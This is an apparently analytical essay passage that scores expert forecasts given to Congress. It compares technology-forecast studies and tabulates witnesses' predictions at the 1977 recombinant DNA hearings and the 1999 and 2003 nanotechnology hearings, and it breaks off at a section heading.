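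People also tend to remember only spectacular forecasts. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, an inquiry by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, says that writers who think long-range forecasting is possible list a few prescient examples, while sceptics list a few disasters. In the late 1960s, Congress's research service compiled 48 pages of wrong predictions for the Senate's space committee, according to *The Erroneous Predictions Multilith* (2021), a Washington Post column named after the document's nickname. The columnist guessed that the committee wanted to silence critics of the space programme's cost.

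Some of these mistakes look less bad when scored properly. The collection begins with the royal committee that advised Spain's monarchs in 1486 not to fund Christopher Columbus, on the grounds that sailing west to Asia would take three years and that there was only ocean in between. The committee was wrong about the ocean, but Asia was much farther away than Columbus believed, and he never reached it. The collection also includes the aviation pioneer Octave Chanute, who wrote in 1904 that flying machines would eventually be fast and would be used in sport, but were "not to be thought of as commercial carriers". Two of his three claims were right. A scorer can avoid this kind of selection by listing all of a witness's forecasts, or choosing a sample by a fixed rule, before checking any of them.

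### How often published technology forecasts come true

Several researchers have scored large sets of technology forecasts from books, reports and magazines. They found success rates ranging from about 10 percent to nearly 90 percent, largely because they used different tests, so their results give only a rough idea of what to expect from witnesses.

The best-known set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener, which listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to grade each one on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" down to "What were they thinking?", and counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was at least "Okay". About 45 percent passed, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser,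 2016). The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The judges disagreed most about ambiguous items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, partly because they described a separate list of 25 innovations as less likely and gave odds of up to five to one for those. If they had assigned a 90 percent probability to each of the 100, their average Brier score would have been about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by assigning 50 percent to each. They may not have meant to be so precise, since they also wrote in the book that they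 were not trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future".

Kott and Perconti reached a much higher figure for military technology. They had ten senior Army scientists judge 81 forecasts for 2020, taken from five sets of writings from the 1990s, one of them a novel. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in a technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in even experimental use. With partial credit, the average was 0.76. Counting every forecast that was at least half true gave 81 percent, and also counting those that pointed to a promising line of research gave 89 percent. The choice of scoring rule alone can therefore raise the rate by 13 points. The scientists made their judgments by 2018, before the forecasts were due, which may have made the 0.76 and 81 percent figures slightly too low.

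Fye and colleagues applied their 30 percent rule to forecasts that named a year. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39 percent of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer ones. Of the nine attributes Fye and colleagues examined, only the horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while forecasts from experts had the highest share of events that eventually happened. This suggests that a witness's claims about where a technology is heading may deserve more trust than the dates attached to them. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so a simple correction, such as adding five years to every date, would not work.

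The lowest rate comes from *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017), which examined the "breakthrough" technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* selected in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. The magazine said it expected them to have "a profound impact on the economy" and on everyday life before long. Funk, mostly using sales figures for 2015, found that only four of the 40 had markets above $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Seven were too vague to check.

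Sales are a reasonable test of economic impact, but Funk chose the $10 billion threshold, and the results depend on the end date. Natural language processing, which the magazine chose in 2001, fell short in Funk's figures but has since become the basis of AI chatbots. The magazine's omissions are harder to excuse, since it never chose smartphones, cloud computing or social networking, all of which had passed $10 billion by 2015. Scoring only the predictions people made misses this kind of failure, and Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their study leaves it out. Scoring testimony this way would also not penalize witnesses for failing to mention something important.

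These four sets of forecasters shouldn't be ranked by their success rates, because each study scored forecasts differently. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that a certain surgical robot would arrive in 2020, and a company began selling it in 2008. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as right, because the robot was on sale by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong, because 2008 falls outside their window of 2014 to 2026. It would fail Funk's test unless sales passed $10 billion, and under Albright's method the result would depend on the opinions of eight judges. The real forecasts also differed in difficulty, and without a contemporary baseline, such as a poll of other experts, nobody can tell which ones were surprising when they were made.

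Comparisons within a study are safer, since the same people applied the same test throughout. Within these studies, forecasts about computing tend to do better than others. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. They also report that about 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's computer and communication forecasts were correct, compared with less than about half in other fields. Albright suggested that steady gains in computing power and falling costs were already visible in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. Fye and colleagues found the same advantage for computers and robots but could not explain it from their data.

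### Who has checked the forecasts made to Congress?

No study that systematically scores forecasts in testimony has turned up, though one may exist. Co-Equal's *Legislative Retrospectives*, which compares predictions about major bills with what followed, notes that people rarely review congressional debates this way. Researchers now have better material. Rudra and colleagues, for example, showed that members' questions at hearings are enough to predict their party, but did not assess whether witnesses' answers proved correct.

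Congress has occasionally tried to put its expectations in writing. In 1977 a committee report on a bill to encourage factories to generate electricity along with steam included what National Journal (1978) called the first "impact forecast". Representative Butler Derrick proposed requiring committees to put such forecasts into all legislation they sent to the floor, which would at least have made the forecasts easy to find later.

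The closest thing to a count of predictions comes from a working paper on committee reports, which staff write and members approve. In *The Politics of Predicting the Future*, Lowande and Weiss (2024) used a language model to extract 12,619 conclusions from 731 oversight reports that two committees and their members produced between 1999 and 2021. They sorted the conclusions into findings of fact, evaluations of past policy, predictions and recommendations, and 14.2 percent were predictions. After adjusting for political circumstances, they estimated that a typical report by the minority party alone contains about 1.5 more predictions than a bipartisan one, and fewer conclusions about the past.

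Lowande and Weiss argue that the two parties find it easier to agree about the past, so they keep to it in joint reports. They add that a party writing alone does not need the other's agreement, and may make bold predictions so that the rest of Congress takes it seriously. The counts fit this explanation but do not establish it. The paper is also a draft with known measurement problems. In early trials, the language model produced conclusions for reports that contained none. Lowande and Weiss revised their instructions and checked the model's output by hand, but they say some errors remain.

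The researchers did not check whether any of the predictions came true. They call partisan reports less accurate on the reasoning that predictions are more likely to be wrong than statements of fact. That is plausible, but it does not show whether a partisan prediction is worse than a bipartisan one. Their measure of how specific a conclusion is does not help much either, because it multiplies average sentence length in words by average word length, so a long, vague sentence can score well. If minority witnesses behave like people who write minority reports, their testimony will contain more forecasts to score. They could then have more wrong forecasts than other witnesses even if each forecast was just as likely to be right.

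## Were the witnesses on genetic engineering right?

Legislators began asking serious questions about genetic engineering in the mid-1970s, so the forecasts they heard have had about fifty years to come true. Their questions then were about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The fullest record is the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), which covers twelve days of testimony to a subcommittee led by Ray Thornton of Arkansas.

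Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Cancer Institute, explained the method on the first day with a string of toy beads. Certain enzymes cut DNA at particular places. A scientist uses one to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that many bacteria carry, and joins in a gene from another organism, a fish in Singer's example. The scientist then puts the ring back into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the fish gene every time it divides, so within hours there is enough of the gene to study. The bacterium may also follow the gene's instructions and make the fish's protein. With a human gene instead, it might make a drug such as insulin, the hormone many diabetics inject.

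### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the controversy to a telephone call in June 1971. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and a student in the laboratory wanted to know whether bacteria would then reproduce the virus's DNA. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, rang Berg to object. *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium, lives in the human gut.

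Other biologists came to share the worry. In the summer of 1974 Berg and colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and agreed to resume work under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued stricter guidelines in June 1976. They banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory security, from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, suitable for the deadliest known viruses. Riskier experiments also required specially weakened bacteria. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama built one strain with 15 genetic defects so that it would die outside the laboratory.

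NIH could enforce its guidelines only by withholding grants, so it could not make private companies follow them. Congress therefore had to decide whether to pass a law that covered everyone.

### Whom the legislators heard

In April 1975, two months after Asilomar, Senator Edward Kennedy's health subcommittee heard from a panel that included Stanley Cohen, a Stanford biologist who had helped invent the technique, and Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist who headed the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Kennedy's second hearing, in September 1976, relied more on representatives of institutions. In a letter that Thornton's subcommittee later printed, Kennedy and Senator Jacob Javits listed the witnesses as the director of NIH, an official of the Environmental Protection Agency, a panel of scientists and the president of the drug manufacturers' association. The senators wrote that the witnesses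 agreed the guidelines should apply to private industry too.

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, handled its experts differently. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and local scientists argued with each other at two crowded public hearings chaired by Mayor Alfred Vellucci in June and July 1976. The council asked for a temporary halt to the riskier work and referred the question to a review board of residents, none of whom did this kind of research. The board questioned experts from both sides for months, then recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead with some extra precautions. Singer, who favoured the research, told the House that future public reviews would be judged against the board's report.

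Thornton seems to have chosen witnesses to fill particular roles. On 29 March 1977 Singer explained the science, Emmett Barkley of the National Cancer Institute described laboratory security, Curtiss covered the weakened bacteria, and Charles Lewis of the Department of Agriculture discussed farming. George Wald, a Harvard biologist with a Nobel prize, argued for much tighter limits. The next day's panel had two supporters from universities, Daniel Nathans of Johns Hopkins and David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and two opponents, Ethan Signer of MIT and Liebe Cavalieri of the Sloan-Kettering Institute. The fifth member was Ronald Cape, president of Cetus, a California biotechnology company. Three of the first ten witnesses were dissenters, probably a larger share than among molecular biologists. Drug company witnesses, including a research executive from Eli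 Lilly, came in April.

None of the March witnesses was an ethicist or spoke for an environmental group. However, according to the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977), NIH had consulted advisers on law, ethics and consumer affairs about its draft guidelines, and the Environmental Defense Fund had petitioned the government to regulate the research. That transcript comes from a competing House hearing on 17 March, which dealt with three bills, whereas Thornton's hearing was more exploratory. Wald said that his deepest concern was whether anyone should have the power to redesign living things, and that this would probably not come up. Thornton replied that he was not limiting the inquiry to specific proposals.

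Many of the supporters had a stake in the research. Nathans disclosed in his written statement that he and a student were using recombinant DNA and that NIH had paid for his research. Cape's company was hiring staff for work it hoped to do. Cavalieri said that he would never work in the field. He wanted Congress to keep scientists off any commission that studied the field's long-range effects, which would have removed the conflict of interest but also excluded most of the people who understood the experiments.

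### Twelve forecasts

Nobody at the March hearings gave a probability that would produce a meaningful Brier score. Robert Krueger of Texas asked the first panel for the percentage chance that the research would cause grave, heritable damage to people, conceding that the witnesses would be "wild guessers, but so are we if we try to legislate." Wald refused, and said that a costly government attempt to estimate the chance of nuclear reactor accidents had persuaded hardly anyone. Singer called the chance of a permanent genetic change in people "vanishingly small" and said that an organism that caused illness was more likely, but would not put a number on either. Curtiss came closest, saying that the chance of an added gene helping a bacterium to survive might well be below one in a million, based on tests at Stanford of more than a million recombinant molecules. But this was a rate per gene,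 and he did not say how many genes people would eventually add.

The witnesses gave no years either. In the table, phrases such as "near future" count as ten years, and predictions that something would not happen are checked up to the end of 2026. The twelve forecasts are among the clearest in the testimony of 29 and 30 March, not a random sample, so the proportion that came true can't be used to estimate how often the witnesses were right overall.

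| Witness | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalieri | Bacteria will make rare drugs, perhaps in the near future | US approval of bacterial insulin in 1982 | Right |
| Cape | Most of the appealing commercial uses won't be profitable for many years | No recombinant drug on sale for five years | Right |
| Signer | The technique won't make insulin cheaper | Steep rises in US list prices | Right |
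| Lewis | It might improve nitrogen-fixing bacteria that live with grasses | Gene-edited bacteria for maize on sale since 2019 | Cannot be scored |
| Baltimore | It may be possible to consider gene therapy in a relatively short time | Federal review guidelines by 1985, first authorised patient in 1990 | Right |
| Cavalieri | Treating genetic diseases will take monumental effort, with a separate approach for each | US approvals for two inherited blood diseases in 2022 and 2023 | Right |
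| Baltimore | Permanent, heritable gene replacement is probably in the far future | First known gene-edited births in 2018 | Right |
| Nathans | Laboratory *E. coli* is highly unlikely to cause an epidemic | No such epidemic | Right |
| Signer | Safety levels will drift downward until an accident happens | Looser rules, but no known accident of the kind he described | Partly right |
| Cavalieri | A genetic disaster could be worldwide and irreversible | No such disaster | Cannot be scored |
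| Wald | The technique will appear very shortly at school science fairs | Classroom kits in common use by about 2000 | Partly right |
| Wald | Federal legislation is inevitable, as everyone concerned agrees | No such law | Wrong |

### Drugs, crops and gene therapy

The opponents' forecasts about drugs held up. Cavalieri thought the research should stop, but he accepted that bacteria would make drugs, "perhaps, in the all too near future." Scientists working with the company Genentech got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and the Food and Drug Administration approved Eli Lilly's version in October 1982.

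Cavalieri said that firms all over the country were rushing into a profitable venture, but Cape replied that profits were so far away that most companies were shying away from the field. Cape had an obvious reason to say this to legislators who feared a reckless industry, but he had also told NIH in a letter six months earlier that large-scale profitable use was many years off. "Many years" is vague, and judging the forecast right depends on reading it as at least five. The history of his own company, Cetus, supports the forecast. Cetus had not won approval for its main drug when it merged with a rival in 1991, and its most valuable invention turned out to be a method of copying DNA that nobody had thought of in 1977.

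Signer's forecast about insulin is the most impressive of the twelve because it contradicted the usual sales pitch and gave a reason. He said that the drug industry "doesn't pass on savings to the consumer," and that it would be simpler to get more insulin from pigs. The US list price of a vial of Humalog, a modified human insulin that Lilly makes by genetic engineering, rose from $21 in 1996 to about $275 in 2017. Lilly cut the price by 70 percent in 2023 after years of political pressure. Prices in other rich countries were far lower, which suggests that Signer was right to look at how the industry sets prices rather than at what insulin costs to make. He lost the argument about pigs, since Lilly stopped selling pork insulin in the United States in the mid-2000s.

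Thornton introduced Lewis by saying that many people expected farming to be one of the most immediate applications. That expectation was wrong, as the first genetically engineered food crop, a slow-softening tomato, did not go on sale until 1994, twelve years after genetically engineered insulin. Lewis was more cautious, saying that recombinant DNA had had no effect on practical agriculture and that most proposed uses were speculative.

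Nitrogen fixation was the use that attracted the most hope. Plants need nitrogen but cannot take it from the air. Beans and other legumes get it from bacteria in their roots, while wheat, rice and maize mostly depend on soil and fertiliser. Lewis thought it "not too farfetched" to imagine improving bacteria that live with grasses. Cohen, in an article that Cape submitted for the record, reported suggestions that moving the nitrogen-fixing genes into plants, or into bacteria that live with crops, might eliminate the need for fertiliser.

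Signer, the witness who knew most about nitrogen-fixing cereals, had led a group that tried to move the nitrogen-fixing genes directly into plant cells by older methods, but he had given up on the idea. He told the subcommittee that success would not end hunger anyway, because a World Bank study had found that feeding all the world's malnourished people would take only 4 percent of the world's annual grain production. No cereal that fixes its own nitrogen is on the market in 2026. An American company sells gene-edited bacteria that supply maize with part of the nitrogen it needs, which is close to what Lewis imagined. Lewis's forecast can't be judged right or wrong, because he gave no date and claimed only that the idea was imaginable.

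Lewis's forecast about pests held up better, though he didn't foresee the form the solution would take. He mentioned *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium that is easy to grow and kills some insects but not the beetle he was concerned about. Companies later put genes from this bacterium into maize and cotton, which American farmers began growing commercially in 1996.

Baltimore separated gene therapy, which affects only the patient, from heritable change, which passes to the patient's children. He expected to be able to consider gene therapy fairly soon and placed heritable change in the far future. His wording was cautious, since people can consider a treatment long before it works. A federal committee had written guidelines for reviewing gene therapy proposals by 1985, and doctors at NIH treated the first authorised patient in 1990. But a legislator who took Baltimore to mean that treatments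 were close would have been wrong, because the United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017, about forty years after his testimony.

Wald told the subcommittee that a man from the Cambridge review board had dismissed human genetic engineering because it might be ten years off. Wald thought ten years was not long. The authorised treatment of 1990 came about 13 years later, at the edge of the 30 percent margin that Fye and colleagues used. If the man meant heritable changes, his estimate was three decades too early.

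Cavalieri's forecast about blood diseases was more detailed than Baltimore's. He described a proposal to take immature blood cells from a patient's bone marrow, add a correcting gene in the laboratory and put the cells back. He called its feasibility highly speculative and warned that every disease would need its own expensive solution. The procedure eventually worked, and in 2022 and 2023 American regulators approved treatments of almost exactly this design for beta thalassaemia and sickle cell disease, with list prices of $2.8 million and $3.1 million. Cavalieri was right that the work would be difficult, but he used this as an argument against the research, and patients with these diseases would probably disagree.

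### Escaped organisms and epidemics

The witnesses argued about hazards with very little direct evidence. Barkley had the best figures, from the Army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick, where staff worked with dangerous natural germs. Infections there fell from about seven per 100 person-years in the 1940s, when staff mostly worked at open benches, to about two in the mid-1950s, after safety cabinets arrived. But Wald counted 423 infections and three deaths at Fort Detrick in 25 years, and he didn't think university biologists with no training in handling germs would do better. Both men accepted that there was no clear case of disease spreading from Fort Detrick's workers to the public, though Wald said nobody had looked systematically.

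The central question was whether a harmless bacterium could become dangerous by accident. Nathans said it could not, or almost certainly could not. The laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, had been growing in artificial conditions since 1922 and could no longer settle in a healthy person's gut. A germ also needs a set of specialised genes to cause disease and spread. Nathans thought it would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to turn K-12 into "some sort of plague bacillus" even on purpose.

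Nathans was right about K-12, the organism he was asked about. No known epidemic has come from it, though laboratories and factories have grown engineered versions in enormous quantities. The virus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic has nothing to do with gut bacteria, and although its origin is still in dispute, nobody has established that it was engineered.

Signer predicted that scientists would get used to the technique, lower their precautions and move to large-scale production, and that an organism with unforeseen properties would eventually escape and perhaps start an epidemic. The first three predictions came true. A few laboratory workers have since caught engineered strains of vaccinia, the virus in smallpox vaccine, usually through needle injuries. These accidents resemble the infections at Fort Detrick more than the disaster Signer had in mind.

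Wald told the subcommittee in 1977 that the danger came from "brandnew pathogens," not old ones. That same year, an influenza strain almost identical to strains from the early 1950s began to spread around the world. Many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they are right, a research accident started a pandemic, but it involved no genetic engineering.

Engineered genes have also spread irreversibly, again not in the way the witnesses feared. Cavalieri said that nobody could clean up a self-replicating microorganism once it escaped. In 2003 an engineered lawn grass escaped from field trials in the American Northwest, and years of work have failed to eradicate it. It is a nuisance to some farmers and irrigation districts rather than a catastrophe. Cavalieri was right that living pollution can be permanent, though this applied more clearly to plants grown outdoors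 than to bacteria in a laboratory.

In one of his best examples, Wald described a scientist at General Electric who had made bacteria that digested petroleum, and had then given *E. coli* the ability to digest cellulose before destroying the cultures as too dangerous. On the morning of the second day, Cape undermined the example by pointing out that this work had not used recombinant DNA. Wald had already testified, so the subcommittee never heard him answer.

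### How expert opinion moved

Several of the scientists who had raised the alarm were less worried by the time they testified. Baltimore said he had "serious fears" when he first joined the public call for caution. He had since learned from specialists in evolution and infectious disease that laboratory organisms rarely survive in the natural world. He still thought it right to worry about genes for toxins, genes for resistance to useful antibiotics, and genes from viruses that cause cancer.

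Berg went further in a letter of 17 October 1977, writing that three years of experience and a deeper analysis had changed his assessment. He said experts in infectious disease were virtually unanimous that a bit of foreign DNA could not turn the weakened K-12 strain into an infectious organism. He concluded that his original fear that new organisms would spread widely was "not supported by presently available evidence." He now called a House bill to regulate the research "unwarranted and unnecessary."

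Berg had a stake in the bill because it would have regulated work like his own. But he gave reasons that others could check, and he relied on specialists in gut infections who had less at stake. They had met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, reviewed the evidence, and agreed that K-12 could not become an epidemic germ.

Much of this was already known. Fredrickson notes that many molecular biologists had received only rudimentary training in handling germs or in how microbes live outside the laboratory. The technique's inventors were the obvious experts to consult and knew a great deal about DNA, but the main safety question fell in a neighbouring field. Thornton heard from hospital and military specialists in infection only in the second month.

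The change also made two political forecasts wrong. In March 1977 nearly everyone expected a federal law. A committee of federal agencies had agreed that one was necessary, and the secretary of health, education and welfare had promised to start drafting it. No bill passed, partly because scientists lobbied against the proposals once they thought the danger was small. The other forecast was Baltimore's. When Richard Ottinger of New York suggested waiting until the experts agreed, Baltimore answered that scientists "will never get their act together, so you'll be waiting forever." Most of them agreed on the risk from K-12 within about two years.

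### Were the warnings mistaken, or did the safeguards work?

There are two possible explanations for why no epidemic occurred. The hazard may have been tiny from the start, in which case the pause and the guidelines wasted time, or the precautions may have prevented the accidents that the scientists feared. Warnings that people act on are generally hard to judge for this reason, but here the precautions did not last, which gives some evidence about which explanation is right.

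NIH loosened its guidelines in 1979 and relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s. Research then grew enormously, most of it at low security levels, and companies moved to the large fermentation tanks that Wald and Signer had worried about. If strict containment had been holding back a serious danger, some sign of it should have appeared. NIH scientists also tested for danger by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into weakened *E. coli* and giving the living bacteria to mice. In 1979 they reported that the mice had not become infected. So the hazard from ordinary genes in K-12 was very small with or without the safeguards.

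The evidence is weaker for experiments that stayed under tight control. Scientists did not freely put botulism toxin genes into common bacteria, so nobody knows what would have happened if they had. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added a single mouse gene to mousepox virus and found that the new virus killed even some vaccinated animals. The original virus was already dangerous, so the result doesn't contradict Baltimore and Nathans's reassurance about feeble laboratory strains, but it does mean that the reassurance can't be extended to every organism.

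Cavalieri would have had a further objection, because he argued that the decision is political when an unlikely event would be terrible. He cited a then-recent case in Michigan in which a flame retardant had got into animal feed. Fifty years without a disaster show that one was unlikely, but not that the chance was zero or that legislators in 1977 should have accepted it.

In his December 2000 foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist at Georgetown University, considers whether the scientists made a mistake. With hindsight, he says, recombinant DNA research posed no unique dangers, but it was prudent to think before going ahead because nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. He estimates that the delay to research was two or three years at most, though he gives no calculation, and he believes that openness about possible hazards increased public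 trust. Walters served three terms on the NIH committee that oversaw the guidelines, so he is partly judging his own work.

His more useful criticism is that the 1976 guidelines had no clear process for revision, which made every proposal to relax a rule look like an attempt to break it. By early 1979 even Singer was complaining that changes were coming too slowly. The rules also made it harder to find out whether they were necessary. Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the controversy, writes that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks."

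On this evidence, Singer and Berg were right to ask for a pause, because they said only that the danger was unknown. The witnesses who told Congress in 1977 that an accident was bound to happen had much less support for their claim, because infection specialists had by then begun to work out how great the danger was.

### The 2015 hearing on engineered human DNA

The House returned to the subject of heritable changes on 16 June 2015, when a subcommittee of its Science Committee held a hearing on the science and ethics of genetically engineered human DNA. Scientists now had CRISPR, which uses a short guide molecule to lead a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. It is far cheaper and more precise than the methods of 1977. That April, a Chinese team had reported using it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

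The witnesses were Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, one of CRISPR's inventors; Victor Dzau, the president of the Institute of Medicine; Elizabeth McNally, a cardiologist and geneticist at Northwestern University; and Jeffrey Kahn, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins. Unlike the March 1977 panels, this one included an ethicist, but it had no outright opponent of the research like Cavalieri. Doudna had already helped organise a public call for scientists to hold off for the time being on making babies with edited genes. Baltimore and Berg had signed it too.

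This time voluntary restraint failed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later, and a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison. Six months after the hearing, Congress had passed a spending law that barred American regulators from considering any such trial, but the law did not apply in China. In 1975 few enough scientists could do the experiments that many of them fitted into one conference centre, and most depended on government grants. By 2018 the tools were cheap and laboratories all over the world had them.

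Treatments that affect only the patient have moved quickly. In December 2023, eight and a half years after the hearing, American regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy, for sickle cell disease. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia used an editing drug designed for one baby's mutation to treat his rare and often fatal liver disorder. As Cavalieri had predicted, the disease needed its own treatment, but the team designed and made it in about six months.

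## Were the witnesses on nanotechnology right?

Members of Congress heard about two different things under the name nanotechnology. One is chemistry and materials science at the scale of nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres wide. Many materials behave differently in pieces this small, so chemists can change a material's colour, strength or conductivity without changing what it is made of. Some sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers used this kind of nanotechnology by 2003.

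The other is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that would build large objects atom by atom, which supporters call molecular manufacturing. According to MIT Technology Review, the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining, but Drexler made it famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* describes a factory with molecule-sized parts, a million times smaller and a million times faster than an ordinary one.

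### Which nanotechnology Congress heard about

Drexler testified to a Senate science subcommittee in 1992, according to *Kim Eric Drexler*, a biographical entry. Al Gore chaired the hearing, on technologies for a sustainable world, and the senators heard about molecular manufacturing from its chief advocate. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had discussed molecular machines in a report the year before. The hearing seems to have left little impression on the Senate. When Senator Ron Wyden opened a hearing of the Senate Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space in September 2002, he called it the "first ever Senate hearing on nanotechnology".

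A House subcommittee heard about both kinds on 22 June 1999. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, represented the chemistry side. Ralph Merkle of Xerox's Palo Alto research centre was a leading supporter of molecular manufacturing. The other witnesses were Eugene Wong of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Paul McWhorter of Sandia National Laboratories. *White House and Congress Show Support for Nanotechnology* (1999), a news report from the American Institute of Physics, records no argument between Smalley and Merkle. All four witnesses agreed that the government had to pay for the research, which the NSF was already helping to fund as one of the main funders.

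The subcommittee's chairman, Nick Smith, said those who had heard the testimony would be "flag bearers" for nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute's *Historical Interest* credits the 1999 hearing with helping win support for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme President Clinton proposed in 2000. Federal spending on nanotechnology was about $230 million a year at the time of the hearing, and President Bush requested $849 million for 2004.

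On 19 March 2003, the House Science Committee considered H.R. 766, a bill to give the National Nanotechnology Initiative a basis in law, and heard only from witnesses on the chemistry side of nanotechnology. The House Committee on Science's *H.R. 766, Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) lists witnesses from the White House science office, IBM, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Cornell University and the investment firm JP Morgan Partners. Several had a stake in the bill. Oak Ridge was building a nanotechnology research centre, the Cornell scientist had founded a sensor company, and the investor ran his firm's nanotechnology portfolio. SpaceNews reported that they endorsed the bill, and Datamation's *Nanotechnology Congress Thinks Big About Small Tech* reported that the trade associations for manufacturers and chip makers did too.

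Molecular manufacturing came up again at the hearing three weeks later, where Ray Kurzweil, Vicki Colvin, Langdon Winner and Christine Peterson testified. Peterson, of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, complained that policymakers had considered only near-term nanotechnology.

The panelists disagreed even about what experts thought. In the House Committee on Science record, Kurzweil wrote that the consensus was that building things with molecular machines was feasible. Colvin said most academic researchers in the field saw substantial problems with self-replicating machines. Peterson called molecular manufacturing controversial, but said that in over 20 years she had not found a substantive technical argument against it. Members could not find out who was right in the five minutes each had for questions.

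### Smalley against Drexler

Smalley had published a technical argument 19 months earlier, in *Scientific American*. He wrote that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control every atom near it, and each atom would need its own tiny arm. The arms would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into a space about a nanometre wide. They would be too sticky as well, because an atom would bond to the arm that carried it and would not come off. In a government report on the effects of nanotechnology, he called tiny self-replicating robots "an impossible, childish fantasy", according to the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*.

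Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold two reactive molecules in the right position to react by ordinary chemistry. Cells already do something similar with ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins. Smalley replied that ribosomes need water and cannot make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would not need water or enzymes, and Smalley doubted that a chemistry of that kind existed.

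The main question was whether mechanical positioning, without a liquid, can control enough different reactions to build useful things. Researchers have since used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, so atoms' tendency to stick to the tool does not always prevent their placement. In 2013 chemists in Manchester reported an artificial molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order, but it took many hours to add a few. Nobody has built anything like Drexler's factory. Smalley has been right so far about what would be built, though this does not prove that molecular manufacturing is impossible.

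### Twelve more forecasts

Kurzweil made seven of the forecasts in the table because he gave far more dates than anyone else. The table is again a selection of clear forecasts, not a random sample. Estimates such as "26 years" get the 30 percent margin that Fye and colleagues used.

| Witness | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smalley, 1999 | In 20 years, nanoscale drugs that hit only cancer cells will replace chemotherapy | Targeted drugs on sale, but chemotherapy still standard | Partly right |
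| Merkle, 1999; Peterson, 2003 | A huge project could deliver advanced nanotechnology in "years to decades" (Merkle) or 10–15 years (Peterson) | No such project | Cannot be scored |
| Kurzweil, 2003 | Most technology will be nanotechnology by the 2020s | True of computer chips, but not of most machines | Partly right |
| Kurzweil | Carbon nanotube circuits will dominate computing in the 2010s | Silicon still dominant in 2026 | Wrong |
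| Kurzweil | By 2010, glasses and contact lenses will provide immersive virtual reality, and separate computers will disappear | Good consumer headsets from 2016, but computers still everywhere | Partly right |
| Kurzweil | Computers will exceed the brain's computing capacity in the 2020s | True by his own estimate of the brain | Right |
| Kurzweil | Nanoparticles' greatest near-term potential is perhaps in delivering drugs | Nanoparticles in COVID-19 vaccines from 2020 | Right |
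| Kurzweil | Robots the size of blood cells will be feasible within 30 years | None by late 2026 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | A machine will surpass any human intelligence in 26 years | Superhuman in some fields by late 2026 | Not yet due |
| Colvin, 2003 | We won't see self-replicating nanomachines | None by late 2026 | Right |
| Colvin | Nanoparticles could have dire effects on health, or be benign | Different results for different materials | Cannot be scored |
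| Colvin | Failure to study safety early could derail the industry | More safety research and no derailment | Cannot be scored |

### Smalley's cancer drugs

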